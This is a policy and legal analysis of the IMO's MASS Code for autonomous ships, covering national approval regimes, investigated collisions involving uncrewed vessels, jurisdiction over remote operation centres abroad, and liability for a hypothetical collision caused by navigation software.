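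*Marit* was designed to cross the fjord with nobody on board, but while it awaits final approval, two people still sail on it and can take control if necessary. On *Yara Birkeland*, both the people on board and staff at the centre in Horten can take control. Under the Code, only one place should exercise control at a time, so the company needs to set out in its procedures what happens if the people on the bridge and at the centre disagree. While the master is on board, the bridge's decision should prevail.

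Norway approves such ships individually. Under its circular on autonomous and remotely operated ships, *RSV 12-2020* (2020), the Norwegian Maritime Authority assesses the new technology and can then certify the ship for domestic trade. The circular refers to the same IMO guidelines on alternatives and equivalents that the MASS Code's approval process follows. Because *Yara Birkeland* and the two barges never leave Norway, the authority can approve them without another State's agreement.

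In late May 2026, SINTEF, Kongsberg and their partners demonstrated in the Oslofjord how one team ashore could manage several vessels as a fleet. The operators' screens normally show only the most critical information about each ship. When one ship needs help, the screens switch to the full view that operators already have for a single remotely controlled vessel. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over responsibility.

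This is a sensible answer to the danger of overlapping problems, but it works only if the second crew is on duty and knows the ship. The company would have to pay for people who are idle most of the time, which reduces the saving that attracted it to fleet management. SINTEF presents the demonstration as proof for customers and regulators that the idea is realistic, but the demonstration could not show how often the second crew would be needed.

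### *Reach Remote 1*: nobody on board

*Reach Remote 1* is a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that surveys the seabed and inspects offshore gas installations. Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, controls it from a centre in Horten, while its owner, Reach Subsea, operates the underwater robot on board. Kongsberg's *Reach Remote 1 Named ‘Ship of the Year 2024’ at SMM* describes a plan for one captain at the centre to control several such vessels at once. Norway could therefore have to decide whether to allow one master for several ships before IMO agrees on any conditions.

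Reach Subsea's vessel *Reach Remote 1* at first worked with a support vessel nearby. On 13 October 2025, the company announced that the Norwegian authority had granted a permit to operate without one (Reach Subsea, "Reach Remote 1", stock exchange notice). According to Kongsberg, the authority had first required extensive reporting and risk assessments. The vessel's early jobs included a survey for Shell at the Ormen Lange gas field and work for Equinor and TotalEnergies.

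In the best-documented failure, seagulls nested on the vessel's satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection. A designer might install two antennas so that one could replace the other, but birds may well nest on both. The operators discovered the problem only in service, which supports the Code's requirement for full-scale tests as well as simulation. Even full-scale tests might miss the problem if they took place outside the nesting season.

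There is also nobody on board to hear a machine going wrong. Reach Subsea and Squarehead are trying microphones in the machinery space, with software that looks for unusual sounds and reports them to the centre in Horten, according to Ocean Autonomy's *Uncrewed maritime operations accelerating rapidly across Norwegian ocean technology sector*. The microphones would restore a little of the ship sense that a remote engineer loses.

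According to SINTEF, *Reach Remote 1* needs 75% fewer crew than the larger offshore ships it replaces, and the remaining quarter all work ashore. Two companies share the operation. Reach Subsea deals with the client and wants to finish the survey, while Massterly has to keep the vessel safe. Their contract should therefore state clearly that the captain in Horten can stop the job.

In May 2026 the United Kingdom accepted Norway's certification of the vessel and cleared it to inspect gas infrastructure in British waters. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), Norway had certified the vessel under IMO's guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, which closely matched Britain's own guidance, and DNV had done the surveys. The agency therefore did not have to repeat most of the checks.

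According to AGCC's *Reach Subsea receives letter of approval for UK operations*, before approving the vessel, the British agency reviewed the operating concept, risk management and verification work and concluded that they were at least as safe as the applicable IMO instruments require. The two States also belong to a group of seven North Sea countries that signed an agreement in 2024 to share knowledge about autonomous ships. A port State without such ties might well have assessed the vessel from scratch.

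For a sister vessel, *Reach Remote 2*, the company instead switched to the Australian flag to work in Australian waters. The vessel began work there in December 2025 and later completed a 26-day remote operation offshore. The Australian regulator's survey certificate covers both the vessel and its remote centre, according to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*. This resembles the MASS Code's approach of approving ship and centre together, though the Code provides for two certificates.

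### Japan: autonomous ships with crews

Japan has certified much larger vessels. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, launched the MEGURI 2040 project in 2020 to deal with a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents. All four ships in the project's second stage now sail on commercial routes (The Nippon Foundation, 2026).

| Ship | Type and size | Route | Passed state inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Ferry for up to 500 passengers, 942 gross tons | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho | December 2025 |
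| *Genbu* | Container ship, 5,689 gross tons | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ship for wheeled cargo, 11,413 gross tons | Kushiro to Hitachi | February 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 gross tons | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The legal basis is a national inspection scheme. A committee of the transport ministry began work on safety standards and inspection methods in June 2024 and published its findings a year later, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). Inspectors check that the sensors, the software that plans routes around other ships and the other components can properly do tasks the crew used to do. The classification society ClassNK certifies each ship before the ministry inspects it.

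The foundation describes the ships as "Level 4", a term borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars. A Level 4 ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The Code's term for these limits is the ship's Operational Envelope. The label therefore gives little information about how a ship is steered on an actual voyage, since a ship could qualify even if its crew steered by hand whenever fog or traffic exceeded the approved limits.

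During the first tests of *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, the autonomous system had an average operational rate of 96% in the sea area, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation*. On a 20-hour passage, the other 4% would be 48 minutes. The route is known for thick fog and fishing boats, and those minutes would matter more if they fell in such conditions. The rate measures how much the system ran, not how often an officer doubted its choices or would have overruled them.

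All four ships keep their crews. *Genbu* was designed and built for autonomous navigation, while the other three are older ships with added equipment. Two centres ashore support them, one at the headquarters of the electronics company Furuno in Nishinomiya and the other in a trailer that a lorry can tow to safety in an earthquake or flood. Their staff can monitor engines and plan routes for several ships at once. If the master is on board, as seems almost certain, the Code's rule on voyage plans would fit this arrangement easily, because a centre could draft a plan for the master to approve.

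A mobile centre can also take over when a fixed centre loses power or has to be evacuated. The Code leaves each company to decide where control should go in those cases. But a trailer helps only if it is already connected and staffed. If its operators have to drive it somewhere first, the ships must rely on their crews or fallback states for several hours.

The project's long-term goal is less clear than its present practice. In March 2026 the foundation said it wanted autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040. In August it described the goal as making half of the coastal fleet crewless. Mitsuharu Matsuura, president of the All Japan Seamen's Union, welcomed the four ships because they should lighten crews' work and attract a new generation to it, which fits the March goal much better than the August one.

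Other claims of full autonomy need the same caution. The British agency calls *Reach Remote 1* "fully autonomous", but operators in Horten control it, and Kongsberg planned to add autonomous functions gradually. *Mariner X*, a nine-metre Norwegian vessel, made what Ocean Autonomy calls an autonomous voyage of more than 500 nautical miles, but people ashore monitored and controlled it throughout. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits China's *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. Although this is a technical achievement, a single voyage cannot show who commands a ship in daily service or how often people step in.

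### Britain: a master at a desk

XOCEAN, a marine data company, runs a fleet of uncrewed survey vessels. Five of them mapped the seabed off the Isles of Scilly while their pilots and surveyors stayed ashore, according to the UK Hydrographic Office's *Plotting a safe course for autonomous vessels* (2024). These vessels are far smaller than the ships IMO had in mind. One of them, *X18*, was 4.58 metres long and weighed 840 kilograms.

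British rules provide several ways to approve remotely operated vessels. The Workboat Code Edition 3, in force since December 2023, covers those under 24 metres. According to *New Workboat Code Includes Remotely Operated Unmanned Vessels for First Time* (Cain and Rousell, 2024), it applies to British workboats anywhere and to foreign ones in British waters. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705* also describes a case-by-case assessment and a general exemption for vessels between 2.5 and 4.5 metres long. A vessel the size of *X18* is eight centimetres too long for the exemption, so its owner has to use one of the fuller procedures.

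For vessels under the Workboat Code, the MCA specifies where the master must be more precisely than IMO does. While in command, the master must be physically present at a remote operations centre and readily available to take control at a steering position. Only one person may be master at a time, and each master must formally hand over command at the end of a shift.

The British guidance thus allows a change of master with every watch, which worried some delegations at IMO. It reduces the risk by having watches overlap, which gives the incoming operator time to learn the situation from the outgoing one. A centre may also be mobile or on a crewed vessel. If the centre falls below its minimum staffing, the vessel it controls should enter a safe state until enough people are back. The MASS Code does not state this rule directly, but a careful Administration could write it into a ship's Operational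 Envelope.

The guidance is unusually detailed on screen work. Operators' breaks should include fresh air and natural light, and the owner should consider the lighting at both the vessel and the operator's desk. An operator in a bright office may misjudge how dark it is at sea, and one who has just come in from the midday sun may need time for their eyes to adjust before looking at a night-time camera picture.

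### National rules beside the Code

Governments have mostly adapted existing approval systems and have not written a general rule about remote masters.

| State | Where the master must be | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Depends on the approval, with people still on *Yara Birkeland*'s bridge | Case by case, under the 2020 circular |
| Japan | Presumably on board the four certified ships | National inspection of autonomous systems |
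| South Korea | Depends on the terms of the trial | Special permission for trials |
| United Kingdom | At a remote centre, for uncrewed workboats under 24 metres | Workboat certificate, individual assessment or exemption |
| United States | General crewing law applies | No national standards yet for small uncrewed vessels |

South Korea's special act on autonomous ships, in force since January 2025, lets the government relax ordinary safety and crewing rules for approved trials in designated waters. This gives developers more freedom than the MASS Code does, but only during trials. A company that wants to run a regular service needs to know what will happen when the permission ends.

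In the United States, the Coast Guard decides which officers and crew an inspected ship needs, and federal law requires the ship to have them "in its service". That phrase could arguably cover an officer working ashore, but Congress did not write the law with remote operators in mind, so a cautious owner would ask the Coast Guard before relying on that reading. The Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) summarises IMO's Code and timetable but does not set out an American procedure for applying them.

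The Coast Guard uses remotely piloted vessels itself. From April to November 2026 it evaluated six ten-metre, wind-powered Saildrones on the Great Lakes. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that human pilots controlled them around the clock from centres in three time zones, and that each vessel had radar, a camera and equipment to broadcast its position. This arrangement was more demanding than any national standard required.

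Britain's approach is closest to the MASS Code on the master's role and goes further than the Code on availability, breaks and handovers. Norway's is closest on procedure, since both Norway and the Code rely on an individual risk assessment and on IMO's guidelines for equivalents. Japan's inspections focus on the ship's equipment, so they provide less guidance on how people ashore should share responsibility with those on board. That will become a serious gap if the project starts to remove crews.

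### Has anyone used the Code yet?

No flag State appears to have announced a MASS Safety Certificate by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because governments need not publicise certificates and IMO has no agreed form for reporting them. But few States are likely to have issued one in five months, given how many tests approval involves.

Operators of ships already in service also have little reason to apply. *Reach Remote 1* and XOCEAN's vessels are much too small for the Code to cover. *Olympia Dream Seto* carries passengers, and the Code excludes passenger ships. *Genbu*, *Hokuren Maru No. 2* and *Mikage* are large enough, but they sail between Japanese ports, and *Yara Birkeland* stays in Norway. A government could still apply the Code to these ships voluntarily, but that would mean more paperwork for ships it has already approved.

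The first natural candidate would be a cargo ship of at least 500 gross tonnage on a short international route, perhaps across the North Sea, where governments have agreed to cooperate. Until such a ship appears, much of the practical experience available to IMO will come from ships outside its Code. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from the four MEGURI ships, and the foundation hopes Japan can use the results to take the lead when IMO writes the binding version. The data should be valuable for assessing sensors and collision avoidance, but they cannot be used to judge how well a master commands from shore, because the masters have all stayed on board.

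### A collision on Lake Erie

Investigators have examined very few accidents in which a remote operator was responsible for a vessel. The fullest official account concerns a small American research vessel and directly addresses what the operator was doing.

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat hit an uncrewed vessel off Monroe, Michigan, at about 20 knots. The uncrewed vessel, a SeaTrac SP-48 less than five metres long, belonged to a research laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and destroyed the research vessel, worth about $186,000.

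The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings on the Lake Erie collision in October 2026. The uncrewed vessel was in a mode that kept it near a fixed position, returning by itself whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A pilot was monitoring it from shore, but only passively (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). Because the vessel could not judge or avoid traffic, the NTSB concluded that it effectively had no proper lookout.

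The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* also reports that the pilot was working at home and that the navigation cameras were off. Home working was probably the lesser problem, because a pilot in a well-equipped centre would have had no camera view either.

It is less certain that an attentive pilot could have prevented the collision. At 20 knots, the boat covered a nautical mile in three minutes, about as long as the shipmasters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed to take over in an emergency. A pilot who needed that long would have had to notice the boat when it was almost a nautical mile away. The research vessel rose only about a foot above the water, a poor height for a camera in waves of about three feet. It also had no horn that the pilot could have used to warn the boat.

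The people on the boat also had little chance of detecting the fibreglass vessel. Their radar and AIS were off, which was legal for a boat of that size, and the vessel's radar echo would probably have been weak anyway. The NTSB's six recommendations therefore covered visibility as well as supervision. It asked the Coast Guard for national standards, the manufacturer for a more visible design, and NOAA for monitoring that suits each vessel's autonomy and surroundings.

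The accident also shows the weakness of holding position as a fallback state near traffic. The SP-48 was holding position as designed, in an area that pleasure boats regularly crossed, and neither its software nor its pilot was checking for them.

### A collision in a wind farm, and two warnings

On 19 September 2025, *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre vessel taking workers to a wind turbine, collided with XOCEAN's *X18* about 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. *X18* sank, and *Iceni Legend* returned to port taking on water through its damaged bow. The six people on *Iceni Legend* were unhurt.

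The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), Britain's official investigator, has finished its inquiry but not yet published its full report. Its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies and a low sun. The matters investigators examined included the vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other and the rules for uncrewed vessels. The interim report does not describe what *X18*'s remote operator saw or did, so nobody can yet fairly say whether the operator had time to act.

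A confidential report to CHIRP, a British programme that collects accounts of safety incidents, probably concerns the same event, though it names neither vessel. According to CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low craft ahead. Glare may affect a remote camera too, but an operator can compare the views from several cameras with the positions other ships broadcast. One of the more important questions for the full report is whether *X18*'s operator could do so.

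Operators can also lose control of a decision while their link to the vessel still works. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel whose marine team was worried about worsening weather, but commercial pressure led to a longer mission. The vessel went beyond its planned limits and capsized in busy waters on the way back. CHIRP called for clarity about who has ultimate authority to launch and recover such vessels.

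On paper, British guidance already gives the master that authority, and it repeats the SOLAS protection from company pressure. The case suggests that this protection is harder to use from shore. A master at sea in bad weather shares the danger, and few managers would argue for long with someone whose life is at risk. When no one is aboard, the manager can present the decision as purely financial, and the equally real danger to other people in a busy channel is easier to overlook.

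CHIRP also describes a near miss between an uncrewed vessel and conventional craft in a busy port. It emphasises equally that both sides must keep a lookout and avoid collision. According to CHIRP, the master and the remote operator are usually ashore, and one person may hold both roles on a small vessel, but an operator may control only one vessel at a time. This limit is far more cautious than the three or six vessels per operator that Norwegian companies and MUNIN's researchers have considered.

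These cases cannot show how safe remote command of a cargo ship would be. In both officially investigated cases, a crewed boat ran into a craft under five metres long that was hard to see. An 80-metre container ship would not be hard to see, but it could do far more damage if its operator missed a small boat. None of the published investigations into these cases covers a failed handover between centres, a master responsible for two ships in trouble, or a cargo ship that lost its link in traffic.

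The distances covered are also small. Nordic USV, a company in Bergen, completed around 10,000 nautical miles of uncrewed operations in 2026, according to Ocean Autonomy. Even with no accidents over that distance, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about one per 3,300 nautical miles, which a cargo ship at 12 knots covers in less than 12 days.

Future investigations will depend heavily on what centres record. On Lake Erie, the vessel's cameras and video recording were off, and *X18* is still on the seabed. The MASS Code's provision for tamper-proof storage at the centre therefore matters, because when a ship with nobody on board sinks, the centre may hold the only record of what its operator could see.

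## Which State has authority over a remote centre, and who is liable for an accident?

After an accident to a crewless ship, the records and witnesses may all be at a remote operations centre (ROC) abroad. The flag State can certify the centre and withdraw the certificate, but it cannot enter or search the building without the host State's consent. A shipowner normally pays compensation for a collision only if someone was careless, which may be hard to prove when a software error caused the collision.

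### One ship, three States

Suppose that *Rowan*, a cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage with nobody on board, flies the flag of State A. A separate company controls it from a ROC in State B. The ship is passing through State C's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast.

| State | May inspect | May forbid | May prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flag) | The ship, and the ROC if B agrees | Use of the ship or the ROC, by withdrawing certificates | The master and operators, if it can bring them before its courts |
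| B (host) | The ROC | Operation of the ROC on its territory | People at the ROC, but not for every accident at sea |
| C (coastal) | The ship in port, and during passage only in limited cases | Entry to its ports, and passage that is not innocent | Offences committed in its waters, if it can bring the suspects before its courts |

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires State A to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship and over its master, officers and crew. Halog, in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, argues that flag States must therefore also exercise jurisdiction over ROCs and their staff. That must be right for a crewless ship, because otherwise the flag State would control the ship but not the people who operate it. But although State A may set rules for a centre in State B, it may not send inspectors or police there to enforce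 them without B's consent.

State B can apply its ordinary law to the building and everyone in it. If its police seized the centre's computers in a tax investigation, *Rowan* would lose its operators mid-voyage. The MASS Code has no provision for B to warn A first.

UNCLOS does restrict State B's power to prosecute. Under article 97, after a collision on the high seas or in a coastal State's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 miles from the coast, only the flag State or the person's own State may prosecute the master or anyone else in the ship's service. Governments adopted this rule to reverse the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas. Read literally, article 97 would prevent State B from prosecuting a foreign master for a careless act in an office on B's own soil. The drafters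 meant to protect officers at sea from foreign courts and did not have such a case in mind, so B's courts might well resist that reading.

### Controlling a centre abroad

According to IMO, its Legal Committee supported using the ISM Code as a possible model for ROCs in 2024 and identified no specific legal obstacle. Shipping companies often have their offices outside the flag State, and the ISM Code already provides for audits there. The flag State can send its own auditors, authorise a classification society or ask another government to carry out the audits. The MASS Code follows this model by including the ROC in the company's ISM audits.

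The model works well for planned audits, because a company that wants a certificate will let auditors in. It is less useful in an emergency. If State A learns that the operators on duty are unfit, it can withdraw the ROC's certificate, but that would leave a ship at sea with no approved centre to control it. A flag State could avoid this by requiring a second approved centre, preferably on its own territory, that can take over before the first loses its certificate.

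The Legal Committee also concluded that centres abroad would require arrangements between the flag State and the host State. Some delegations raised the same concern in the joint working group that May. One argued that a ROC, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag State's territory, so States may need to define the flag State's jurisdiction clearly. The territorial comparison is dated, since modern law bases a flag State's authority on the ship's nationality, but the conclusion is sound. The group saw no need to pursue these concerns, and the Code contains no model agreement. A useful agreement would give the flag State's inspectors access at short notice, require recordings to be preserved after an accident, and require the host State to give warning before it closed a centre or arrested an operator on duty.

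*Law enforcement in autonomous shipping* questions the "genuine link" that UNCLOS requires between a ship and its flag State. It proposes a rule based on the location of the remote operations centre, which would give more authority to the State where the operators are. However, if centres in different countries took turns controlling a ship, the State in charge would change with each handover, and a coastguard would have to find out which centre was in control. It would be simpler to keep the flag State in charge and require the State hosting the centre to help.

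### May a coastal State refuse an uncrewed ship?

State C may refuse to let *Rowan* into its ports and other internal waters. It may also set conditions for entry, such as a tug escort or a crew on board before the ship reaches the breakwater. A ship in distress traditionally has a right to seek shelter, but that right rests largely on danger to human life, so a crewless ship has a weaker claim.

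In the territorial sea, by contrast, ships of all States have a right of innocent passage, meaning passage that does not prejudice the coastal State's peace, good order or security. State C may regulate traffic and safety there, but under article 21 it may not apply its own rules on the "design, construction, manning or equipment" of foreign ships unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. C generally may not turn *Rowan* away only because it has no crew, since that would amount to imposing a manning rule.

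State C's best reply is that STCW's rule that watch officers must be physically present is generally accepted, though State A could answer that STCW does not apply to a ship with no seafarers on board. Even if C won that argument, breaking a watchkeeping rule would not by itself make the passage a threat to C's peace, good order or security. C might be able to penalise the owner, but it would still have no clear right to exclude the ship.

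Friedman raises the possibility that a ship's sensors could make its passage non-innocent by gathering information or interfering with a coastal State's communications, even unintentionally. The specific provisions in article 19 cover acts "aimed at" doing these things, so accidental recording fits them poorly. The general test is broader and might cover, for instance, a ship that streamed detailed pictures of a naval base to a centre in a hostile State. State C may also suspend passage temporarily in specified areas when its security requires it, but it may not discriminate among foreign ships, so it could not use this power to keep out only crewless ships.

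One State told the Maritime Safety Committee that it had a right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. That is correct for ports and internal waters, but too broad for ships passing through the territorial sea. The resolution adopting the Code does not change this. Friedman read the draft resolution as urging coastal States to admit ships that comply with the Code. In the adopted version, IMO urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships but does not mention entry to territorial waters.

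When *Rowan* calls at a port in State C, an inspector may find nobody on board to question and most of the records in State B. China proposed that IMO consider how port inspectors should get access to certificates and records from both the ship and the ROC, and the joint working group passed the proposal to the Maritime Safety Committee. Under the adopted Code, a ship's logged data should be available on request to the Administration and to marine investigation authorities, but the provision does not mention port inspectors. State C can still detain a ship if it has clear grounds to think the ship is unsafe.

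China also wanted arrival paperwork to include basic information about the ROC and its operators. One delegation objected to supplying more data about a centre than is needed to operate the ship safely. A port authority needs at least a telephone number where it can reach someone at the centre.

### How liability works now

The scoping review found that IMO's liability treaties could generally accommodate autonomous ships. The pollution rules generally could, but liability for collisions comes under an older treaty outside IMO that is harder to apply to software.

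| Area of law | Who is liable | Must a claimant prove fault? | Where the law assumes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (1910 Collision Convention) | The owner of the ship at fault | Yes | Courts look for a careless person |
| Oil from tankers (1992 Civil Liability Convention) | The registered owner | No | Protects the "crew" from claims |
| Fuel oil from other ships (2001 Bunkers Convention) | The owner, bareboat charterer, manager and operator | No | Hardly anywhere |
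| Limits on liability (1976 convention and 1996 protocol) | Caps what the owner and others pay | Only to break the cap | Breaking the cap depends on what a person knew or intended |
| Criminal law | The master or another individual | Usually | Some offences require presence on or near the ship |

Under the 1910 convention, a ship's owner pays for a collision if the ship was at fault. If both ships were at fault, their owners divide the loss in proportion to each ship's fault. If the collision was accidental or its cause is unclear, each side bears its own loss. The convention also abolished legal presumptions of fault, so the claimant has to prove it. Courts have normally found fault in people's actions, such as an officer keeping a poor look-out or a manager sending the ship to sea with a broken radar.

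A claimant could argue that the convention refers to the fault of the *vessel*, so a ship that fails to give way is at fault no matter what was steering it. The wording allows this reading, and victims would not have to investigate the ship's software. But this reading comes close to liability without fault, which the rule on accidental collisions seems to exclude.

Liability for oil pollution is strict, so a claimant has to prove the damage and its cause but not carelessness. This makes a spill caused by software no harder to claim for than one caused by an officer's mistake. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention protects crew members and others who perform services for the ship from most claims. A remote operator may not count as crew, but is probably protected as the owner's employee or agent, or as someone who performs services for the ship.

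Both pollution conventions also excuse the owner if a third party who intended to cause damage was *wholly* responsible for it. A hacker who ran a crewless ship aground might fit that description. Claimants would argue that weak security at the ROC was partly to blame, and if they were right, the owner would still have to pay.

International liability rules have a larger gap for newer fuels. LISCR (2026), which runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the Legal Committee found no international liability regime for substances such as ammonia, hydrogen and liquefied natural gas when ships burn them as fuel. If a developer chose one of these fuels for a crewless ship, victims of a leak would have to rely on national law.

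An owner can usually limit its total liability to a sum based on the ship's tonnage. For *Rowan*, the limits are about 3.3 million special drawing rights (SDR) for property and 6.6 million for death and injury. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account and is worth more than a US dollar. To break the limit, a claimant must prove that the owner personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. Software has no intentions, so the claimant would have to show that a senior manager sent the ship out knowing, for example, that its system often missed fishing boats.

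Claimants seldom pursue a master for money, because the owner has insurance and the master has little to pay with. The greater risk to a master is criminal prosecution. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spanish authorities held its captain in custody for 83 days, and in 2016 Spain's Supreme Court sentenced him to two years in prison. A master ashore in another country would avoid immediate arrest, but might be arrested on a later journey. Some offences would not cover a remote master. Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, for example, limits the offence of endangering a ship to conduct "while on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity".

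### A software error on *Rowan*

One night, eight miles off State C, *Rowan*'s image-recognition software labels the trawler *Tern* as a buoy. The collision regulations require *Rowan* to keep clear of a vessel that is fishing, but it holds its course. An operator at the ROC is watching the display and the master is supervising from the next desk. For four minutes the display shows a "buoy" moving at three knots, and neither questions it. The alarm sounds 25 seconds before the collision. *Tern* sinks and one of its crew is injured.

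| Defendant | What *Tern*'s owner would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Rowan*'s owner | Carelessness by someone for whom the owner answers | The operators work for another company |
| Master | The master personally fell below the standard of a competent master | Little money to recover |
| Remote operator | The operator fell below the standard of a competent watchkeeper | Little money to recover |
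| ROC company | Its staff were careless, or it failed in training, staffing or maintenance | It may have few assets and be in another country |
| Software supplier | Careless design, testing or warnings | The evidence is in the supplier's hands |

The claim against *Rowan*'s owner is the strongest. A buoy that moves at three knots is a clear sign of error, and a competent watchkeeper would have checked it. A court would have little reason to excuse the owner on the ground that the operators were another company's employees. The owner hired that company, and the 1910 convention makes an owner liable even for the fault of a compulsory pilot, whom the owner did not choose.

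Suppose *Tern* was worth 5 million SDR and had no one on look-out, so the court puts a quarter of the blame on it. *Rowan*'s owner would owe 3.75 million SDR for the boat, which the liability limit would reduce to about 3.3 million. The injured crew member could claim full compensation from *Rowan*'s owner, who could recover a quarter of the compensation from *Tern*'s owner. If *Rowan* also spilled fuel oil, State C could recover its clean-up costs without proving that anyone was careless.

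The master and the operator would each answer for their own conduct. Failing to avoid the collision after the alarm was probably not negligent, because they had only twenty-five seconds, and masters in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed about three minutes to take over in an emergency. Ignoring a moving buoy for four minutes probably was negligent, at least for the operator. Whether it was also negligent for the master depends on what supervising involved. A master who was following the same display has no better excuse than the operator, but one who was dealing with another ship might have a better one.

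The ROC company's liability depends partly on whether it counts as the ship's "operator". The convention on limits lets an operator limit its liability. In 2021, in a case about the unmanned barge *Stema Barge II*, the English Court of Appeal held that a company whose workers had run the barge's machinery was not its operator, because the word implied some management or control of the ship beyond physically working it. A ROC company that only steers on the owner's instructions might not count as an operator either, although it could still limit its liability if the owner was responsible for its acts. After a fuel spill, the company would want to argue that it was not the operator, because the Bunkers Convention makes the operator strictly liable. A company that manages the voyage as well as steering the ship is more likely to be the operator under both conventions.

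*Tern*'s owner has no contract with the software supplier and would normally have to prove negligence. An error in the software would not be enough to prove it, since careful developers also make mistakes. The injured crew member may have an easier claim in the European Union, where a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The crew member would have to prove a defect, the injury and the link between them, but not negligence, and a court may presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. *Tern*'s owner could not use the directive to claim for the boat, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

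*Rowan*'s owner could try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, which may well cap the supplier's liability. The cap would not bind *Tern*'s owner. The supplier also could not normally rely on the shipowner's limit, so the owner of a more valuable vessel than *Tern* would have a strong reason to sue the supplier as well. Under the Code, software should be auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. This would help a claimant find the right defendant, but it creates no right to compensation.

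All these claims depend on the logs. The Code calls for data that can be used to reconstruct the ship's operation, including its automated decisions, but the minimum storage period is only 30 days and private claimants have no right of access. *Tern*'s lawyers should therefore ask a court within days of the collision to order the company to preserve the data.

Suppose instead that the display had shown a stationary buoy in a plausible place, the operators had been attentive, *Rowan*'s owner had followed the approved procedures, and the supplier had tested the system thoroughly. *Tern*'s owner would struggle to prove that anyone was at fault and might recover nothing for the boat, even though *Rowan* ran it down. On a conventional ship, an officer who mistook a lit trawler for a buoy would almost certainly have been negligent.

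Which States may prosecute also depends on where the collision happens. If it happens eight miles from the coast, State C may bring charges, but it would have to ask State B to extradite the master, and many States refuse to extradite their own nationals. If it happens twenty miles out, only State A and the master's own State could prosecute under article 97.

### Should the master answer "at all times"?

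Under the Code, the master is responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times", even while software steers or the link is down. A coastguard therefore always has one person to deal with, and a company cannot refer every question to a contractor. A master who is accountable for the voyage also has a reason to refuse an unsafe one.

The objection to holding a master ashore liable is that the master may be unable to prevent an accident caused by faulty software or a lost link. Blaming the master then would not make the next voyage safer, and it could draw attention away from the people who designed and approved the system. The risk is greatest in criminal cases, because prosecutors can more easily charge one named master than work out which of a supplier's engineers made a mistake.

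Much of this dispute comes from using "responsible" to mean both in command and personally liable. A master asleep on a conventional ship remains in command, but if the officer on watch causes a collision, the owner pays as the officer's employer. The master is personally liable only for personal failings, such as poor standing orders. Courts should apply the same distinction to software. The Code has no rules on compensation, so its wording does not require harsher treatment of the master, but a prosecutor could still quote "at all times" against a master who had no chance to act. IMO could prevent that by stating in the binding Code that the phrase describes command and does not make the master automatically liable for the software's errors.

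A remote master may also lack some protections that other masters have. In March 2025 IMO's Legal Committee adopted guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained over alleged crimes (*Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)*, 2025). The guidelines cover due process, arbitrary detention and wages during proceedings. A master who works in an office may not count as a seafarer, so governments should state that the guidelines apply to ROC staff.

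### Strict liability for more autonomous ships

According to IMO, one State raised "possible strict liability for MASS of higher levels of autonomy" at the Maritime Safety Committee's May 2026 session and linked it to the Code's preamble. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

The proposal would close the gap in *Tern*'s second case, because a victim would no longer have to prove carelessness in a system that only the owner and the supplier can examine. The owner is also better able than a fishing family to insure against software errors and to negotiate with the supplier over who bears their cost. Strict liability for oil pollution shows that shipowners and insurers can operate under such a rule.

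IMO's report of the session records no reply to the idea. The most obvious objection is that a collision usually involves two moving vessels, and both may be at fault, whereas the owner of a polluted beach did nothing to cause the damage. If a speedboat without lights hits a crewless ship, the speedboat's owner should not recover full compensation. Reducing compensation to reflect the victim's own fault would meet this objection.

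The phrase "higher levels of autonomy" is a harder problem, because the Code has no levels and a ship can change its mode of operation during a voyage. If strict liability applied only while software was in control, an operator could reduce the owner's exposure by taking over seconds before a collision. Liability should therefore depend on what was in control when the danger arose. Developers could also object that they would face a heavier burden than conventional ships do, even if their system proved safer. This objection has some force, though a safer ship would have fewer accidents to pay for.

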